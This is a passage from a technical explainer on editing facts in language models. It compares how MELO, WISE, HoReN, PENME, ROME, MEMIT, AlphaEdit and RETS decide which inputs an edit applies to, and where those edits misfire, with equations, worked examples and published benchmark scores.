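Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output, $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. MELO divides the two matrices into blocks, each usually two columns of $B$ and the matching two rows of $A$. It trains one block on each batch of edits, so a new batch doesn't overwrite the weights trained on earlier ones.

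A database records which block belongs to which edit. It groups the keys of edits with the same answer into clusters, each with a center and a radius. When an input arrives, MELO processes it in these steps:

1. It finds the cluster whose center is nearest to the input's hidden state.
2. If the input lies within that cluster's radius, MELO finds the nearest key in the cluster and activates the block that the key points to.
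3. If the input lies outside the radius, MELO sets the added weights to zero, and the original model answers.

Unlike in GRACE, matching a stored key doesn't determine the answer, because a block can hold 100 edits. The added weights still have to produce the right answer from the input.

MELO updates its clusters much as GRACE updates its keys, and it can also lose edits. If a new edit falls too close to an existing cluster with a different answer, MELO shrinks the cluster and deletes any earlier edits now outside it. Yu and colleagues found that a larger initial radius reduced the number of clusters but caused more conflicts and forgotten edits.

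In their tests on the same three tasks, MELO matched or beat GRACE on nearly every measure. The clearest gain was on the Supreme Court documents, where accuracy on the original task was 0.96 with MELO and 0.81 with GRACE. On zsRE, MELO scored 0.97 on unseen wordings and GRACE 0.94. The edited models were all small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

MELO also makes edits much faster than GRACE because it trains a whole batch together. On the small T5 model, it made 2,464 edits per minute, compared with 48 for GRACE. Yu and colleagues also report that MELO adds fewer parameters for 1,000 edits, about 120,000 compared with 510,000. But their figure for GRACE assumes a separate value for every edit. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' test, the 137 keys needed about 70,000 trained parameters.

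### WISE: measuring what the edited copy would change

WISE has no list of keys. Its gate compares an MLP's original second matrix, $W_2$, with the edited copy, $W_2'$, and measures how much the copy would change the MLP's output for a given input. Let $k(x)$ be the vector that the MLP multiplies by its second matrix. Wang and colleagues define the routing score as

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert (W_2' - W_2)\, k(x) \rVert_2$$

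Before training, the two matrices are identical, so every input scores zero. Training on the Burnham edit changes the copy, and the score rises for inputs whose $k(x)$ interacts strongly with those changes. A reworded question about the British prime minister should therefore score higher than a question about an unrelated subject.

Ordinary training does not guarantee a clear gap between the two kinds of input, so WISE adds a term to the training loss. For an edit prompt $x_e$ and an unrelated input $x_i$, the term is

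$$\begin{aligned} L_a = {}& \max(0,\ \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0,\ \beta - \Delta(x_e)) \\ &+ \max(0,\ \gamma - [\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i)]) \end{aligned}$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$ (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to LoRA's). The loss pushes the scores of unrelated inputs to 5 or below and those of edits to 20 or above, and it adds a penalty if the two scores are less than 10 apart. If an unrelated input scores 8 and an edit scores 16, the three parts of the loss are 3, 4 and 2, for a total of 9. Once the scores reach 5 and 20, they are 15 apart and all three parts are zero.

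The threshold $\epsilon$ is the smallest score that WISE has recorded for any edit:

$$\epsilon = \min_{x_e} \Delta(x_e)$$

An input with a score above $\epsilon$ goes through the edited copy, and every other input goes through the original matrix. All edits share this threshold, so a single edit that trained poorly can lower it for all of them. If three edits score 24, 21 and 13, the threshold is 13, and an unrelated question that scores 15 goes through the edited copy. If the third edit had scored 20, that question would have gone through the original matrix.

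The gate determines only whether some edit applies, and the copy has to produce the answer. To reduce interference between edits, WISE divides them into groups and trains each group in a separate copy, where only a random 20% of the entries can change. It then merges the copies into one. Another version keeps several copies and uses the one with the highest score.

With one zsRE edit to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE reached 0.98 reliability, 0.92 generalization and perfect locality. GRACE missed most paraphrases in the same test. After 100 edits, WISE still had 0.81 generalization and perfect locality, but its reliability had dropped to 0.90. Its reliability falls further over longer sequences of edits.

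Wang and colleagues also trained WISE without the extra loss term. After 1,000 edits, locality was 0.72 instead of 1.00, but reliability rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization from 0.72 to 0.79. The loss term therefore improves locality but makes the edits themselves somewhat less effective. The locality questions had no connection to the edits, so these scores don't measure whether WISE can separate a question about Britain's prime minister from one about Canada's.

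WISE increases answering time by about 3%, and its extra matrix adds 0.64% to the model's parameter count. With a single merged copy, neither figure grows as more edits are made.

### Comparing direction instead of distance

HoReN, a 2026 method by Fang and colleagues, builds on GRACE's codebook but changes how it compares vectors. It scales every key and every input's vector to length 1, then compares them by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. Fang and colleagues argue that a hidden vector's direction identifies the fact, while its length varies with factors such as the prompt's wording and length.

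HoReN also moves the input's vector slightly toward the stored keys before looking for a match, weighting the most similar keys most heavily. This brings a paraphrase that is already close to one key even closer to it, but barely moves an unrelated input, which is about equally far from all the keys.

Fang and colleagues tested these changes separately with 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B. Generalization was 0.07 with ordinary distance, 0.33 with cosine similarity, and 0.93 with the additional step. Locality was about 0.99 in all three cases. It was only 0.63 to 0.68 on WikiBigEdit, which has harder negatives.

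HoReN also avoids the lost edit in the worked example. When a new edit matches an existing key but has a different answer, HoReN adds another entry and leaves the old one unchanged. The operator still has to choose a threshold for each family of models. Fang and colleagues used similarity thresholds of 0.80 to 0.85 for Llama 3 models and 0.55 to 0.60 for models based on Qwen.

### Inspecting and removing edits

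Besides protecting unrelated answers, a separate memory makes edits easier to trace. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that weight edits are hard to trace, which matters if a malicious user has edited a model to produce hateful text. An operator can detach GRACE's codebook from the model and examine each entry. In the paper's zsRE test, for example, one key covered five wordings of a question about which war Carlos W. Colby fought in, all with the answer "American Civil War".

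The values are vectors that people can't read, but an operator can run test questions through the model and record which key each one matches. Hartvigsen and colleagues did this with the wordings they had set aside, and found that some keys matched too many questions when the initial radius was large. An operator could use the same check to find keys that are likely to misfire.

Deleting an entry from GRACE's codebook removes its effect without changing the model's weights. But an entry may hold several edits, so deleting the Colby key would undo the edits for all five wordings. Deletion also doesn't reverse a split. In the worked example, removing key B leaves A's radius at 1.2, and the reworded question about Britain still gets the old answer. To restore the edited answer, the operator would need a log of earlier radii or would have to submit the edit again.

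Removal is less precise in methods that train edits together. Clearing one of MELO's blocks removes the whole batch of edits stored in it. WISE mixes all its edits in one copied matrix, so an operator can discard that matrix to recover the original model but can't delete an individual edit.

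## Why key-based gates misfire or miss

A gate that compares hidden states can misfire on an out-of-scope input or miss an in-scope one. Suppose an edit's key lies at distance $d_p$ from a paraphrase and $d_n$ from a hard negative. The gate treats both correctly only if its radius $r$ satisfies

$$d_p < r \leq d_n$$

If the hard negative is nearer to the edit's key than the paraphrase is, no radius works, because any radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the negative. If the paraphrase is nearer, a suitable radius exists, but the gate may be using a different one.

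### Shared words

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that hidden states often reflect the words in a prompt more than its meaning, a problem they call lexical bias. Suppose an edit changes the answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can lie nearer to the edit's key than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" does. The Portsmouth prompt differs from the edit prompt by one word. It also ends with the same word, which matters for a gate like GRACE's that compares only the last token.

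To measure the bias, they took an edit prompt, one paraphrase, and one irrelevant prompt that shared many words with the edit from each of 500 CounterFact records. They ran all three through T5-small, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, averaged the hidden states over the tokens, and checked whether the paraphrase or the irrelevant prompt was nearer to the edit prompt. The result varied by layer, as a later section describes. At the second layer, on another 500 examples, the irrelevant prompt was nearer 46% of the time on T5-small, 10% on GPT-2 XL and 11% on Llama-2-7B.

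Even the lower figures are a serious problem for a gate, because each example included only one irrelevant prompt and a deployed model receives many. If all edits share one radius, it also has to be large enough to include the most distant paraphrase of any edit and small enough to exclude the nearest negative of any other.

zsRE barely tests for this bias. Rizwan and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of tokens two prompts share, divided by the number that occur in either. On CounterFact, the average overlap with the edit prompt was 0.40 for paraphrases and 0.43 for irrelevant prompts, so counting shared words cannot tell them apart. On zsRE, it was 0.40 and 0.09.

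### PENME's learned projection

Rizwan and colleagues developed PENME, which passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network and compares the output with the keys. The base model is unchanged. The network is meant to produce vectors that are close together when two prompts mean the same thing and far apart when they only look alike.

The network trains on pairs of prompts. Let $x$ be the projected vector of an edit prompt and $z$ that of another prompt. The loss for the pair is

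$$L = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - z\rVert^2 & \text{if } z \text{ is a paraphrase} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ m - \lVert x - z\rVert)^2 & \text{if } z \text{ is irrelevant or another edit} \end{cases}$$

This is a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart until they reach the margin $m$. With a margin of 10, a paraphrase at distance 3 adds 4.5 to the loss, while an irrelevant prompt adds 24.5 at the same distance and nothing at distance 12. The loss also pushes different edits apart, because otherwise a paraphrase of one edit may land nearest to the key of another.

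PENME then gives each edit its own threshold. If $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the projected training paraphrases of edit $i$, the threshold is

$$\delta_i = \max_j \lVert x_i - p_j \rVert + \tau$$

For training paraphrases at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and a $\tau$ of 0.1, the threshold is 0.6. The allowance $\tau$ is needed because new paraphrases tend to lie somewhat farther from the key than the training ones. New irrelevant prompts tend to lie nearer to it than the irrelevant prompts used in training, so a large $\tau$ causes misfires.

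The projection removed most of the wrong orderings. After training on 1,000 examples, the share of the 500 test cases in which the irrelevant prompt was nearer fell from 46% to 6.4% on T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% on GPT-2 XL, and from 11% to 0% on Llama-2-7B. Rizwan and colleagues then tested the complete gate with 2,000 CounterFact edits and 1,000 zsRE edits:

| Model | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | zsRE generalization | zsRE locality |
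|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

These scores measure the gate's decisions, not the model's output. A paraphrase counts as a success if it matches the right key within the threshold. PENME then returns the stored answer as text, so in this form, like the simple lookup, it would answer a true/false question about the edit with a name. The codebook could instead hold GRACE's vectors or MELO's block numbers.

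PENME also needs much more data than GRACE, which makes an edit from one prompt and its new answer. For each CounterFact edit, PENME's projection network trained on one of the dataset's paraphrases, three more written by ChatGPT, and half of the irrelevant prompts, with the other half kept for testing. CounterFact's irrelevant prompts for an edit usually follow the same pattern, so training on "The twin city of London is" should make a test prompt about Portsmouth easier to classify correctly.

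In a separate test, Rizwan and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 other CounterFact records, froze it, and added new edits one at a time. On Llama-2-7B with CounterFact, locality stayed at 0.87 and generalization fell from 0.91 to 0.82. On zsRE, locality fell from 0.99 to 0.72 and generalization from 0.97 to 0.79. The learned space therefore carries over well to new edits of the same kind but less well to another dataset.

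Rizwan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining misfires to edits with unusually large thresholds, but their figures suggest that shared words still play some part. On Llama-2-7B, irrelevant prompts that triggered a misfire had a word-overlap score of about 0.27 with the edit they matched, compared with 0.10 between correctly ignored irrelevant prompts and their nearest edit.

### Vector length

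Two hidden states can also be far apart only because one is longer than the other. Suppose a key has length 10 and a paraphrase points in the same direction but has length 14, so the distance between them is 4. A question about another subject has length 10 and points 20 degrees away from the key, so its distance from the key is about 3.5. A radius of 3.8 would miss the paraphrase and misfire on the other question. Cosine similarity ignores length. It is 1.00 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the other question, so a threshold of 0.95 would treat both correctly.

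HoReN, which Fang and colleagues built on GRACE's codebook, uses this comparison. It averages the hidden states of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and scales the result to length 1, giving the input vector $q$. The keys $k_i$ also have length 1, so the cosine similarity between $q$ and a key is their dot product $q \cdot k_i$. HoReN applies the edit with the most similar key if that similarity exceeds a threshold $c$.

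Before the comparison, HoReN moves the input a short way toward the stored keys:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad u = \frac{\sum_i p_i k_i}{\lVert \sum_i p_i k_i \rVert}, \qquad q' = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma u}{\lVert (1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma u \rVert}$$

The weights $p_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the most similar keys. The vector $u$ is the weighted average of the keys, scaled to length 1, and $q'$ is the moved input. Fang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 20 and $\gamma$ to 0.1 for every model. The step comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which a distorted pattern moves toward the stored pattern it most resembles. The step is damped, meaning the input moves only part of the way to $u$.

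Suppose the codebook holds 1,000 keys, and a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.80 with the right key and 0.40 with each of the others. The right key then gets about 75% of the weight, so the paraphrase moves mainly toward it. If an unrelated input has a similarity of 0.40 with every key, each key gets 0.1% of the weight, and the step doesn't favor any edit.

Fang and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately, using 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B:

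| Comparison | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE's ordinary distance | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Vectors scaled to length 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Scaled vectors and one step (HoReN) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| One step without scaling | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Scaling accounts for a quarter-point gain, and the step for a much larger one. But the step is short, raising a similarity of 0.80 to only about 0.84 when nearly all the weight falls on the right key. At HoReN's threshold of 0.85 for this model, the step then lets through paraphrases whose original similarity was between about 0.82 and 0.85. A slightly lower threshold would accept those too. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed when they compared the versions, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain a lower threshold alone would achieve.

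### Why a stronger pull destroys locality

More steps bring paraphrases closer to the right key, but they also bring unrelated inputs closer to some key. Without damping, each step would replace the input with a weighted average of the stored keys, so even an unrelated input would land among them. Fang and colleagues proved that repeating the undamped step always leads to a fixed point among the keys. Damping only slows this process. Each damped step keeps about 90% of the current vector, so after eight steps less than half of the original input remains.

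The measurements agree with this account. Locality was about 0.95 with two steps, 0.6 with four, and near 0.07 with eight or more. Generalization was highest with one to four steps, so extra steps reduce locality without a lasting benefit. HoReN takes only one step. It also stores each new key in its original position and moves only the input. If it stored moved vectors, every new key would start closer to the existing ones, and the keys would gradually crowd together.

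The last row of the ablation shows that even a single step is harmful if the vectors keep their original lengths. The weights depend on dot products, which grow with length. Suppose an input of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with key A, which also has length 1, but only 0.2 with key B, which has length 10. The dot products are 0.9 and 2.0. With $\beta$ at 20, practically all the weight goes to B, so the input moves toward B's edit even though it is much more similar to A.

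### Length and word overlap are separate problems

Scaling vectors to the same length does not remove lexical bias. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) scaled all vectors to length 1 and tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on triplets like those from the PENME study. They counted a triplet as a success only if the edit prompt and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the irrelevant prompt. Shared words still caused errors throughout the models, though fewer in the later layers. Instruction training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

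HoReN's near-perfect locality on zsRE is only weak evidence that it avoids lexical bias, because zsRE's negatives share few words with the edits. Its locality was much lower on WikiBigEdit, whose negatives resemble the edits more closely. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that lack a clear division into subject, relation and object. Lexical bias is another plausible cause, but they did not test HoReN on CounterFact.

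CounterFact also has a gap, because its irrelevant prompts mostly replace one name with another. The 2026 study found that models trained specifically to produce sentence embeddings separated these prompts from paraphrases almost perfectly. The same models did much worse on pairs of descriptions that differed only in an attribute, such as a color, or in a relation, such as who does what to whom. A gate that does well on CounterFact may therefore still apply the Burnham edit to "Who was UK prime minister in January 2026?", where only the date puts the question out of scope.

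The choice of tokens also affects both errors. On CounterFact, the 2026 study found that averages over all tokens separated paraphrases from irrelevant prompts better than the last token did. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the last token of a decoder-only model is a poor guide to meaning. But averaging is not enough by itself. In the HoReN ablation, the version with GRACE's distance also averaged the last 60% of tokens and still missed nearly every paraphrase.

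Fang and colleagues also varied this percentage. With 1,000 edits, averaging only the last 30% or less of the tokens gave generalization of 0.47 to 0.67, because so few tokens carry too little of the prompt's meaning. Averaging 80% or more reduced locality to 0.74 to 0.84. They explain that many prompts open with similar words, so including those words makes unrelated questions look similar.

### Conflicts between stored edits

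Edits can also interfere with one another because GRACE shrinks the radii of nearby keys that have different answers. Wang and colleagues found that the radii shrank exponentially as conflicts accumulated over 15 consecutive zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B.

This explains why an initial radius of 500 generalized no better than a radius of 1. At 500, almost every edit with a new answer is close enough to an existing key to cause a split. For example, if the second key is 6 away from the first, both radii shrink to 3, half the distance between the keys. If a third key is then 2 away from the first, the first key's radius shrinks to 1. A paraphrase 2.5 away from the first key would get the right answer after the second edit but not after the third. A small initial radius avoids many of these conflicts, but it covers few paraphrases from the start.

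Rizwan and colleagues counted the conflicts that this system of radii, which GRACE and MELO share, produced with CounterFact edits. They added several paraphrases of each edit to the codebook, because both methods need them to generalize:

| Edits | Codebook entries | Entries with a reduced radius | Forgotten entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 269 | 21 | 24 |
| 150 | 785 | 114 | 132 |
| 300 | 1,554 | 268 | 301 |

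The number of forgotten entries rose from 9% of the codebook's size at 50 edits to 19% at 300. An edit can survive the loss of one entry if its other wordings remain, so these percentages are not the share of edits lost. The paper's main text gives a different codebook size for 300 edits, 1,682.

Conflicts depend heavily on the data. On zsRE, 1,000 edits needed only 658 entries because many edits had the same answer and could share a key. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed 137 for the same number of edits in their own zsRE test. CounterFact has more varied subjects and relations but very similar phrasing, which puts edits with different answers close together.

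PENME stores one entry per edit (300 entries for 300 edits) and never merges entries or reduces a threshold because of a conflict. Like HoReN, it therefore can't lose an edit through a split. A paraphrase can still match the wrong edit if that edit's key is nearer, which is why PENME pushes edits apart during training.

### The same rule can be too wide or too narrow

A distance rule can misfire on one dataset and miss most paraphrases on another. Rizwan and colleagues ran GRACE and MELO alongside PENME and obtained these scores:

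| Editor and model | Dataset | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, T5-small | zsRE | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| GRACE, T5-small | CounterFact | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| GRACE, GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| GRACE, GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MELO, GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| MELO, GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 0.02 | 1.00 |

On T5-small with zsRE, GRACE's gate was too wide. It covered nearly every paraphrase but also changed about a quarter of the answers to unrelated questions. On CounterFact with the same model, the gate missed most paraphrases and still misfired on some irrelevant prompts, as one would expect if irrelevant prompts are often nearer to the edit's key than paraphrases are. On GPT-2 XL, GRACE's gate was far too narrow for both datasets, while MELO applied edits to almost every zsRE question and to almost no CounterFact paraphrase.

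GRACE and MELO could score higher than this, because Rizwan and colleagues tuned PENME's $\tau$ but mostly used a software library's default settings for the other editors. Their result for GRACE on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 zsRE edits also looks wrong. They report a reliability of 0.10 and a locality of 0.59, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 0.93 and 1.00 for the same combination.

On newer decoder-only models, GRACE consistently applies edits too narrowly. After 1,000 zsRE edits, Fang and colleagues measured a generalization of 0.05 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 on each of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-based model. Locality was 1.00 on all four. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports the same pattern after 2,000 edits on CounterFact and zsRE, where GRACE was strongest on locality but weak on paraphrases.

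SERAC, which decides scope with a trained classifier instead of stored hidden states, also scores low in the PENME comparison. On Llama-2-7B with CounterFact, its generalization was 0.65 and its locality 0.37. Rizwan and colleagues got these figures from their own rerun of SERAC, and some are doubtful. With T5-small as the base model, SERAC's reliability was only 0.017. They attribute this to the original work's use of T5-large, which they say reasons better. But the original work used T5-large only as the base model and answered edited questions with a separate T5-small network. The paper also reports identical T5-small scores for SERAC on both datasets and for fine-tuning on zsRE, which suggests a copying error.

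## Weight edits without a gate: what sets their scope

Without a gate, the effect of a weight edit on each input depends on how similar that input's key is to the edited key. "Key" here means the vector that an MLP multiplies by its second matrix. For ROME, a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### ROME's rank-one update

ROME changes the second matrix of a single MLP, written $W$ here, which Meng and colleagues treat as a store of keys and values. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys for what the model has already learned, and the columns of $V$ the matching values. They assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit, so that it minimizes $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

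$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

An edit adds one pair: the key $k_*$ should now retrieve the value $v_*$. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible and the new pair exactly:

$$\min_{\hat W} \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, handles the constraint. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12 \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*)$ to zero gives

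$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, which is symmetric, the result is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The constraint determines $\Lambda$. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which explains the name Rank-One Model Editing. ROME needs only $C$, not the old keys and values. Up to a scale factor that cancels, $C$ is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

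To get $k_*$, they put the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, run these through the model, and average the keys at the name's last token. To get $v_*$, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the new answer to the edit prompt. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.

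### The share of the change that another input receives

For an input with some other key $k$, the output of the edited matrix changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = s(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every input therefore gets the same change, multiplied by its own share $s(k)$. The edited key has a share of exactly 1.

Suppose keys have two entries and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so that text in general uses the first direction more than the second. Let the edited key for the United Kingdom be (2, 1), the key of a paraphrase (2, 0.8), and the key of a question about Canada (2, −0.5). Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. The two shares are

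$$\frac{0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 0.8}{2} = 0.90, \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 0.5}{2} = 0.25$$

If the identity matrix replaces $C$, both directions count equally:

| Matrix used for $C$ | Edited key (2, 1) | Paraphrase (2, 0.8) | Neighbor (2, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, 4 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 1 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

All three keys have the same first entry, but many other keys are also large in that direction, so the match is weak evidence that two inputs concern the same subject. The covariance reduces the weight given to this match, so less of the edit reaches Canada, but slightly less reaches the paraphrase too. One step of plain gradient descent on this output would add a matrix with the same shares as the identity row, which may partly explain why the effects of fine-tuning spread so easily to other subjects.

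The share of the change that a key receives varies gradually, with no cutoff at which the edit stops applying. A key at (2, −1) gets none of the change, one at (2, −0.9) gets 5%, and one at (2, 1.6) gets 130%. Whether a partial change alters the answer depends on the later layers and on how much more probable the old answer was than the alternatives. A quarter of the change might leave an answer about Canada in place if its lead was large but overturn it if the lead was small. So the edit's actual boundary differs from question to question, and the developer doesn't set it.

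Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighboring subjects to expose this kind of leak, because they tend to be close to the edited subject in the model's internal space. ROME did well. On GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer on 96.4% of paraphrases, and its comparison accuracy on the neighboring subjects was 75.4%, down from 78.1% before editing. In one example, an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the ROME edit, the model still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before, but after the MEND edit it placed him in medicine too.

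### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME's exact constraint is designed for one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which replaces the constraint with a squared error, so that old and new pairs compete in one least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys, and those of $R$ the differences between each new value and what $W$ currently returns. The change to the matrix is

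$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the setting, mentioned earlier, that protects other knowledge. For a single edit, the share that an input receives works out as

$$\frac{k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k_*}$$

With $C_0$ equal to the $C$ of the example, the edited key gets 0.67 of the intended change, the paraphrase 0.60 and the neighbor 0.17, so the neighbor still gets a quarter of what the edited key gets. For a single edit, a larger $\lambda$ would weaken all three changes by the same factor, leaving their relative sizes the same.

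MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a hidden state for layer 8, at the last token of the subject, that makes the model give the new answer. Then it updates the layers from the bottom up. The update to layer 3 is meant to close one sixth of the gap to that target, the update to layer 4 one fifth of the remaining gap, and so on, until the update to layer 8 is meant to close whatever is left. If each update closes its full share, every layer contributes one sixth of the total change. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each update because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

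After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in a single batch, the model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of edit prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighboring subjects, it preferred the correct answer to the new one 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. The balance between paraphrases and neighbors varied by relation, with a visible trade-off for edits to a product's owner or an athlete's sport. With only a few edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases and slightly worse on neighbors. Meng and colleagues think ROME probably generalizes better because of its exact constraint.

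### AlphaEdit: directions that a sample of keys does not use

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aims to prevent any change to preserved knowledge instead of penalizing it. The method collects keys $K_0$ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that none of the sampled keys uses. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these eigenvectors, the matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ removes every other direction from a vector. AlphaEdit multiplies its weight change by $P$, so for the sampled keys

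$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

and the outputs stay exactly as they were. Fang and colleagues then drop the penalty on preserved knowledge and fit the new facts freely within the remaining directions. Another term protects earlier edits. For a first, single edit, the share relative to the edited key is $k_*^\top P k / k_*^\top P k_*$, which is ROME's formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$.

Suppose the sampled keys use only the first direction of the example, so $P$ keeps only the second entry of each key. A preserved key at (2, 0) gets none of the change, and the paraphrase gets 0.80 of it. But the question about Canada at (2, −0.5), which isn't a combination of sampled keys, gets −0.50, so its output moves in the opposite direction by half as much as the edited key's. The protection covers only the sampled keys and their combinations, not every fact stored in the model. It is also approximate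 in practice. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep all directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01.

In the published scores, AlphaEdit preserved facts about neighboring subjects better than MEMIT, but not fully. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, specificity was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the test and measured 69.0% for AlphaEdit. On Llama 3.2 1B, which the original paper did not cover, specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. They point out that the projection comes from a fixed sample, so its guarantee applies only to that sample, and they found that performance declines when the number of edits goes well beyond the original tests. On zsRE, where the negatives are unrelated to the edits, the score didn't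 fall.

### Misfires on other facts about the same subject

No choice of covariance or projection matrix can separate two prompts that begin with the same subject's name. ROME and MEMIT read the key at the last token of the name, a position that Meng and colleagues chose with causal tracing, an experiment on where a model recalls facts. In a decoder-only model, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. The prompts "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" and "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" therefore produce the same key at "Messi" and receive the same share of any edit. Even when the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", ROME computes $k_*$ from the name after random text, so the key represents the subject alone.

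The later layers have to use the new value for one relation and ignore it for the others, but they often fail. In *Relation Also Knows* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that Messi was a native speaker of Chinese. The model then named Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona, which is a misfire because the edit concerned only his language. *Precise Localization of Memories* describes an edit that makes Los Angeles the next Olympic host city, after which the model also gives Los Angeles as the previous one.

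To measure this, Liu and colleagues added prompts to CounterFact that keep the subject and change the relation. They measured comparison accuracy against the model's original answers, so the unedited model scores 100%. ROME scored 41.1% on GPT-2 XL, 48.5% on GPT-J and 53.6% on Llama-2-7B. The true damage may be greater, because the test can miss some changed answers. In the Messi case it compares "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese", so a model that switched to Shanghai Shenhua could still pass.

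Newer models have the problem too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.41 to 0.65 on RippleEdits questions about other relations after edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Edited masked diffusion models, whose tokens can use the text on both sides, scored 0.51 to 0.73. The higher range fits the explanation, because the subject's hidden state in these models can reflect a relation that comes later in the text, but the two ranges overlap too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

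Attention may make the leak worse. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mask over a fixed set of weight positions reversed over 80% of the edits used to find it and 70% of edits on unseen facts. If such different edits depend on the same weights, ROME and MEMIT may work largely by making later tokens attend too strongly to the subject, leaving the old fact in place. This would also explain why mentioning the Louvre led the edited GPT-2 to say Obama was born in Rome.

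### Editing after the relation is known

Liu and colleagues' remedy, RETS, takes the key from the last token of the relation, where the hidden state can reflect both the subject and the relation. It edits a later layer than ROME does, for example the 36th of GPT-2 XL's 48. This creates the opposite risk, that the edit will affect other subjects, because prompts with the same relation now have similar keys whatever their subject. RETS therefore collects keys $K_s$ from prompts about other subjects and replaces $C$ in ROME's formula with $C + K_sK_s^\top$.

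The numerical example shows how this works. Adding the neighbor's key (2, −0.5) to the covariance lowers the neighbor's share from 0.25 to 0.12, while the paraphrase's share falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. On GPT-2 XL, with 10,000 CounterFact edits made and tested one at a time, the results were:

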